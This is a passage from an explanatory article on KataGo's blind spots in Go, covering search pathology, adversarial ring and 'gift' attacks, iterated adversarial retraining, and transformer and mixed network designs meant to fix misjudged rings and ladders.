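Husna also had KataGo play against the solver from 120 positions in the perfect games, and KataGo kept the win in 109 (90.8%). The thesis reports that KataGo used 100 simulations per move, while the paper reports 500. With 100 simulations, KataGo had chosen correctly in 98.3% of single positions from these games, but a win requires a series of correct moves. At that rate, KataGo would get six in a row right about 90% of the time. Many of the mistakes involved long corridors of empty points, where KataGo tended to prefer a simple capture worth slightly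 less than the best move.

### Can more search make a correct program choose worse?

Averaging can lead to a worse decision even if the program evaluates every position correctly. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) demonstrates this with artificial games. In the strictest version, a player in a winning position has exactly one winning move, and every other move loses.

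Suppose each player always has ten moves and the search explores all of them equally. At the start, one of our player's moves wins and nine lose. The table shows the share of positions that are winning for our player below the winning move and below one of the losing moves.

| Moves from the start | Below the winning move | Below a losing move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% |
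| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 90.9% |

After one move, the shares for the correct move and the mistake differ completely. At the second move, only one of the opponent's ten replies keeps the advantage gained from the player's mistake, so averaging all ten equally makes the mistake hard to detect. By the fourth move, the two shares are almost identical. A larger search that adds many of these deeper positions can therefore do worse than a small one.

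PUCT normally avoids this by giving more simulations to the better replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan still found the effect with less extreme exploration, using UCT and evaluations modelled on those of a chess program. In the strictest games, it appeared with every setting they tried, but it almost disappeared when each alternative move had only a 50% chance of being a mistake.

Most Go positions should be closer to the forgiving games because they have many acceptable moves, but a half-point endgame with one winning move is closer to the strict games. This could help explain why KataGo's choices got worse in some of the solver's puzzles, but nobody has shown that it does. KataGo also evaluated those positions inaccurately, which could have caused the decline by itself.

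### When a longer search prefers the overrated move

In puzzle C.3, the search rejected the losing move J13 despite its high prior because the positions after it looked worse. F11 was also a losing move and had a low prior, but the search gave it more and more simulations because the positions after it looked better than those after K1.

To expose an overrated move, the search needs to find one good reply for the opponent and evaluate the resulting position correctly. PUCT then sends more simulations to that reply, and the overrated move's average value falls. The error remains if the network overrates the player's position after every reply the search examines. It can also remain if the player has a later move that the network wrongly evaluates as an escape. The search favours that move on the player's turn, so a single overrated continuation can keep the estimated value of the whole line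 too high.

Choosing the move with the highest average also favours overestimated moves. If ten moves are equally bad and their estimates have independent errors of about 0.05, the best-looking move will, on average, look about 0.08 better than it is. More simulations reduce the part of this error that varies between positions, but not the part shared by every position in the move's branch. In C.11, where winning and losing moves looked almost equally good, KataGo's final choice may have depended mostly on the shared part.

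Rings especially favor the wrong move. If KataGo defends a threatened ring, the group is safe and the network correctly predicts a win. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the ring can die, but the network still evaluates it as safe and also counts the points gained by the other move, so the losing move looks slightly better than the winning one. Additional simulations then push KataGo further toward leaving the ring undefended, until the search reaches the capture often enough to lower that move's average value.

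## Can retraining or a different network design remove the blind spots?

Nobody has a short algorithm that judges ring groups in the middle of a fight, so KataGo's developer couldn't add another input feature as he had for ladders. He changed the training games instead, and other researchers have tried changing the network's design. Both approaches have made ring attacks harder, but retrained attackers have beaten every defence that researchers have tested them against.

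### Self-play that starts from ring positions

In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's public training run so that 0.08% of its self-play games started with a ring attack already under way. He wrote the starting positions by hand, following the strategy of the original adversary, the program that had learned to beat KataGo. KataGo played on from these positions, and its network learned from the games as it did from any others.

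The new games give the network labels that ordinary self-play rarely produces. Both copies of KataGo may misjudge the ring at first, but the search can find the capture once it is close, and the recorded result then contradicts the network's estimate. Although the new games make up only one game in 1,250, they probably increased the supply of examples by at least 80%, because Wu had estimated that fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand contains a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason.

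*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the original adversary's win rate dropped steadily as the new training went on. The adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even when KataGo used just 32 simulations.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. This took about 1,155 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, roughly half as much as the adversary's original training. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations, and seven of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000. With only 40 games, the true rate at 100,000 simulations could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

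Retraining still made KataGo harder to beat, since the original adversary had won 82% of its games against the 2022 network at a million simulations. The attacker also needed more computation than before for each percentage point of win rate. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack require too much computation.

### Larger rings and a gift of two stones

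In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo after more of this training. By then Wu had added positions from online players who had found other kinds of ring, and the share of games starting from prepared positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had received more than twice as much training on such positions as the one from May 2023.

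| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's simulations | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before retraining | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | new version with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

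The adversaries had also received more training, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. But the extra examples hadn't removed the weakness. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network, but the researchers still trained another ring attack that beat the May network in more than half of its games. The new attack made KataGo form a longer, larger ring than the original attack did.

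In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, letting the adversary capture both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules in use forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary uses the extra turn to revive a dead group. Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one".

KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its input features marks moves that the rule forbids. That feature probably doesn't help in time, because the recapture only becomes illegal after KataGo has given away the two stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that giving them away wouldn't have benefited KataGo even without the rule. Training the attack took 6% as much computation as training the network it beat, but the attack was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

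### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to notice a new attack and prepare positions from it. Tseng and colleagues automated this by alternately training KataGo and the adversary, starting with the 2022 network and the original adversary.

1. KataGo's network trained until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
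2. The adversary then trained against the new network, until it won most of its games or reached a limit on computation.

They repeated this nine times. They were willing to give up some of KataGo's strength in normal games, so the share of games they devoted to the attack was more than 200 times Wu's initial share.

Each new network quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 simulations. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played very weakly apart from its one trick. The networks also remained good at beating adversaries from earlier rounds, since their training data still included games against them.

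Yet the final adversary won 42% of its games against the final network at 65,536 simulations, after training with about a quarter of the computation used to train that network. The rings it attacked usually had a very small group inside. Every adversary in the series attacked rings, but the size and position of the ring varied, as did the group inside it. These differences hardly affect how difficult the position is for a person, yet what the networks learned from one version didn't carry over to the next.

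A real attacker wouldn't have access to the intermediate networks, so the researchers also trained a separate adversary against only the final one. It started from an early version that beat KataGo without using rings, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations, with less than 5% of the network's computation.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which this adversary gets KataGo to form bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points, and it is normally an efficient shape because the opponent can't easily cut it. The first joint appears at move 24, and by move 102 KataGo has a large ring.

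At 4,096 simulations this adversary won 4% of its games, and further training improved it little. The original adversary had won 97% against the 2022 network at the same number of simulations, so nine rounds of training gave substantial protection against an outsider who has to start again. But the 42% result suggests that an attacker with a different starting point or more computation might do better.

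### A network without convolution

The programs known to misjudge rings all used convolutional networks, although two are closed-source and only probably did. If these networks misjudge a ring because information has to travel around it from neighbour to neighbour, a design without that restriction might not have the problem.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. Its main operation is attention. For each board point *i*, an attention layer computes

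$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where *j* runs over every point on the board, *v_j* is the information from point *j*, and the weights *a_ij* sum to 1. The network calculates the weights from what it has computed so far about the points. One layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners. Each point also enters the sum only once, which in principle gives the network a way to collect a ring's liberties or eyes without going around the ring and counting some of them twice.

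The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play games, using a recipe close to KataGo's. With 32,768 simulations per move, it won two of three games against professionals, and the project's page *Vision transformer* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that level. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of search.

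The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 simulations. After further training, the adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 simulations. The transformer also misevaluated rings on an 11×11 board.

The failure can occur without convolution. A network that could count each liberty only once still has to learn to do so, and its training games may do little to teach it. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem, but they suggest that self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself gains little from exploring unusual strategies.

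### Mixing convolution with attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025 version) proposes a less drastic design, ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Convolution is meant to recognise local shapes, and attention is then meant to connect distant parts of the board.

ResTNet uses the same convolutional blocks as AlphaZero. Before a transformer block, it turns the grid of board points into a list, row by row, so a 19×19 board becomes 361 entries. After the block, it puts the entries back in their original places. The conversion preserves each point's position, and the attention weights also depend on the relative position of two points.

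The researchers compared 11 arrangements of six blocks on the 9×9 board, training each on a million self-play games. The table shows five of them, with R for a convolutional block and T for a transformer block. Each network played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move.

| Arrangement | Time per evaluation | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RRRRRR | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 3.7 ms | 56.0% |
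| RRTRRT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |

The order of the blocks matters a great deal, since RRTRRT and TRRRRT perform very differently despite having the same number of each kind. Networks seem to need some local processing before attention becomes useful. The pure transformer network was probably also weaker because it was slow, evaluating fewer than half as many positions in two seconds as the convolutional one.

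The tests on the full-sized board used the two ten-block networks from the earlier ladder test, one purely convolutional and one mixed, with its blocks arranged RRRTRRTRRT. Both learned from human games on the Tygem server to save computation. With five seconds per move, the mixed network won 60.9% of its games against early ten-block KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. Both test networks were far smaller and weaker than the networks KataGo uses today.

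### How the ladder probe counts uncertainty

In the ladder test, the mixed network got 80.01% of ladders right and the convolutional one got 59.15%. The researchers had trained the extra output on each frozen network to give 1 if the fleeing group would escape and −1 if it wouldn't. They counted an output above 0.5 as predicting escape and one below −0.5 as predicting capture. They treated anything in between as "unknown" and counted it as wrong.

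If the group escapes and the network outputs 0.4, the output is closer to the right answer than to the wrong one but gets no credit. A network that always output 0 would score 0%, not 50%.

The paper doesn't separate uncertain answers from confidently wrong ones, so the convolutional network's 59.15% is hard to interpret. The other 40.85% could all be uncertain, in which case the network was never wrong when it gave a definite answer, or all confidently wrong, in which case it did little better than a coin toss. Some of the mixed network's gain could also come from greater confidence rather than from recognising more ladders. It still gave far more definite, correct answers, and with 166,500 test ladders, the difference can't be due to chance.

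### A smaller error on rings

The ring test used 24 games that the original adversary played against KataGo. The researchers added an output to each network that predicts who will own each point at the end, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. They averaged the squared difference between the prediction and the true owner.

| True owner | Prediction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White (−1) | −1, certain and right | 0 |
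| White (−1) | 0, undecided | 1 |
| White (−1) | 1, certain and wrong | 4 |

The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, much worse than if it had been undecided everywhere. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.5, so it was almost certain of the wrong owner. Errors this close to 4 are possible only if the average covers mainly the disputed stones, since both networks would get most of the board right.

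The mixed network removed most of the extreme mistakes but was still unreliable on rings. It reduced the average error to 1.07, did better in 20 of the 24 games, and never had an error above 3.2. But its average error was still slightly worse than answering "undecided" every time, and its error was above 1 in 11 games.

The networks also played against the original adversary from the same 24 openings, each of which already contained a ring. With 30 games per opening, the adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. The results varied widely between openings; the mixed network lost none of its games from one and half from another.

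This is a large improvement for a change that involved no extra ring positions and no knowledge of the attack. However, the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's moves, and the researchers don't report training it against ResTNet. Tseng's transformer also did well against the original adversary and then lost most of its games to the retrained one. (The 2.5% and 23.91% aren't comparable, because the ResTNet games started with the ring in place.)

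The convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it misjudged rings badly. Tseng's suggestion about self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, although self-play may make the problem harder to correct. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a shortage of examples could explain why networks trained on either misjudge them. The convolutional network was also fairly weak, so its errors may have had several causes.

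### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

In an interview for the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the examples added by hand. He still considers the problem unsolved, because the network can misjudge a large enough ring in some combinations of circumstances.

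KataGo 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, after Tseng's tests, was the first official version to support transformers. KataGo's training site describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. In September the site added that training problems were probably keeping them weaker than they should be, and that the developers were experimenting with fixes. None of these notes mentions ring groups.

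AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to review games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" since it switched to the transformers, but this is a vendor's impression without measurements to support it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the current networks against ring attacks, using either the old adversaries or a new one.

The transformers may do better but still have some blind spots. They are much stronger than Tseng's transformer, and if their training data still include the prepared positions, they combine retraining with a different design. But the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a new attack after more than a year of retraining, so greater strength alone is weak evidence that the blind spots are gone.

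Since October 2025, KataGo has also included an experimental fix for people who use it to analyse games. If a user plays out a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, a cache keeps the new evaluation. When the user goes back to an earlier position, the search is then much more likely to find that move. The option is off by default, and it only helps after the user has reached a position where KataGo finds the move.

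### What each repair needs

Adding ladder inputs to KataGo required knowing that the network misjudged ladders and having an algorithm to read them. Retraining removes the need for an algorithm, because the program can play out the prepared positions itself. Someone still has to find the fault, and the gift attack shows that fixing one fault doesn't help with an unrelated one.

Retraining also needs examples of many variations. Wu lists some of the ways capturing races can differ: the number of liberties, how many are shared, the size of the eyes, whether there is a ko, and whether three or four groups are involved instead of two. Five such features with ten cases each would give 100,000 combinations. KataGo recently generated about 400,000 training games a week. If 0.3% of them started from prepared positions, playing one game for each combination would take more than a year and a half.

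A network generalises to some extent, so it doesn't need to see every combination. But in Tseng's experiments, the network didn't generalise far enough to recognise rings that a person would consider nearly the same. Wu thinks people can often understand the idea from a few examples, while networks depend much more on having seen enough variations.

A better network design can help even if nobody has identified the fault. ResTNet improved on both ladders and rings, although its main training targeted neither. But a better design can only make the right rule easier to learn, and the network still needs games in which that rule matters. Redesign and retraining therefore complement each other, since a network that connects distant stones more easily should need fewer prepared positions to learn about rings. A direct test would train convolutional and mixed networks on the same ring positions,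 then train a new adversary against each.

Errors on perturbed positions are harder to fix by retraining, because nobody can tell in advance which pointless stones will mislead the network. Lan's search method could find examples automatically, but no one appears to have measured whether training on them makes a network less sensitive to new perturbations.

Finding the examples can take much more computation than learning from them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defending networks. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to discover attacks with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might reveal strategies like the ring attack without anyone searching for them.
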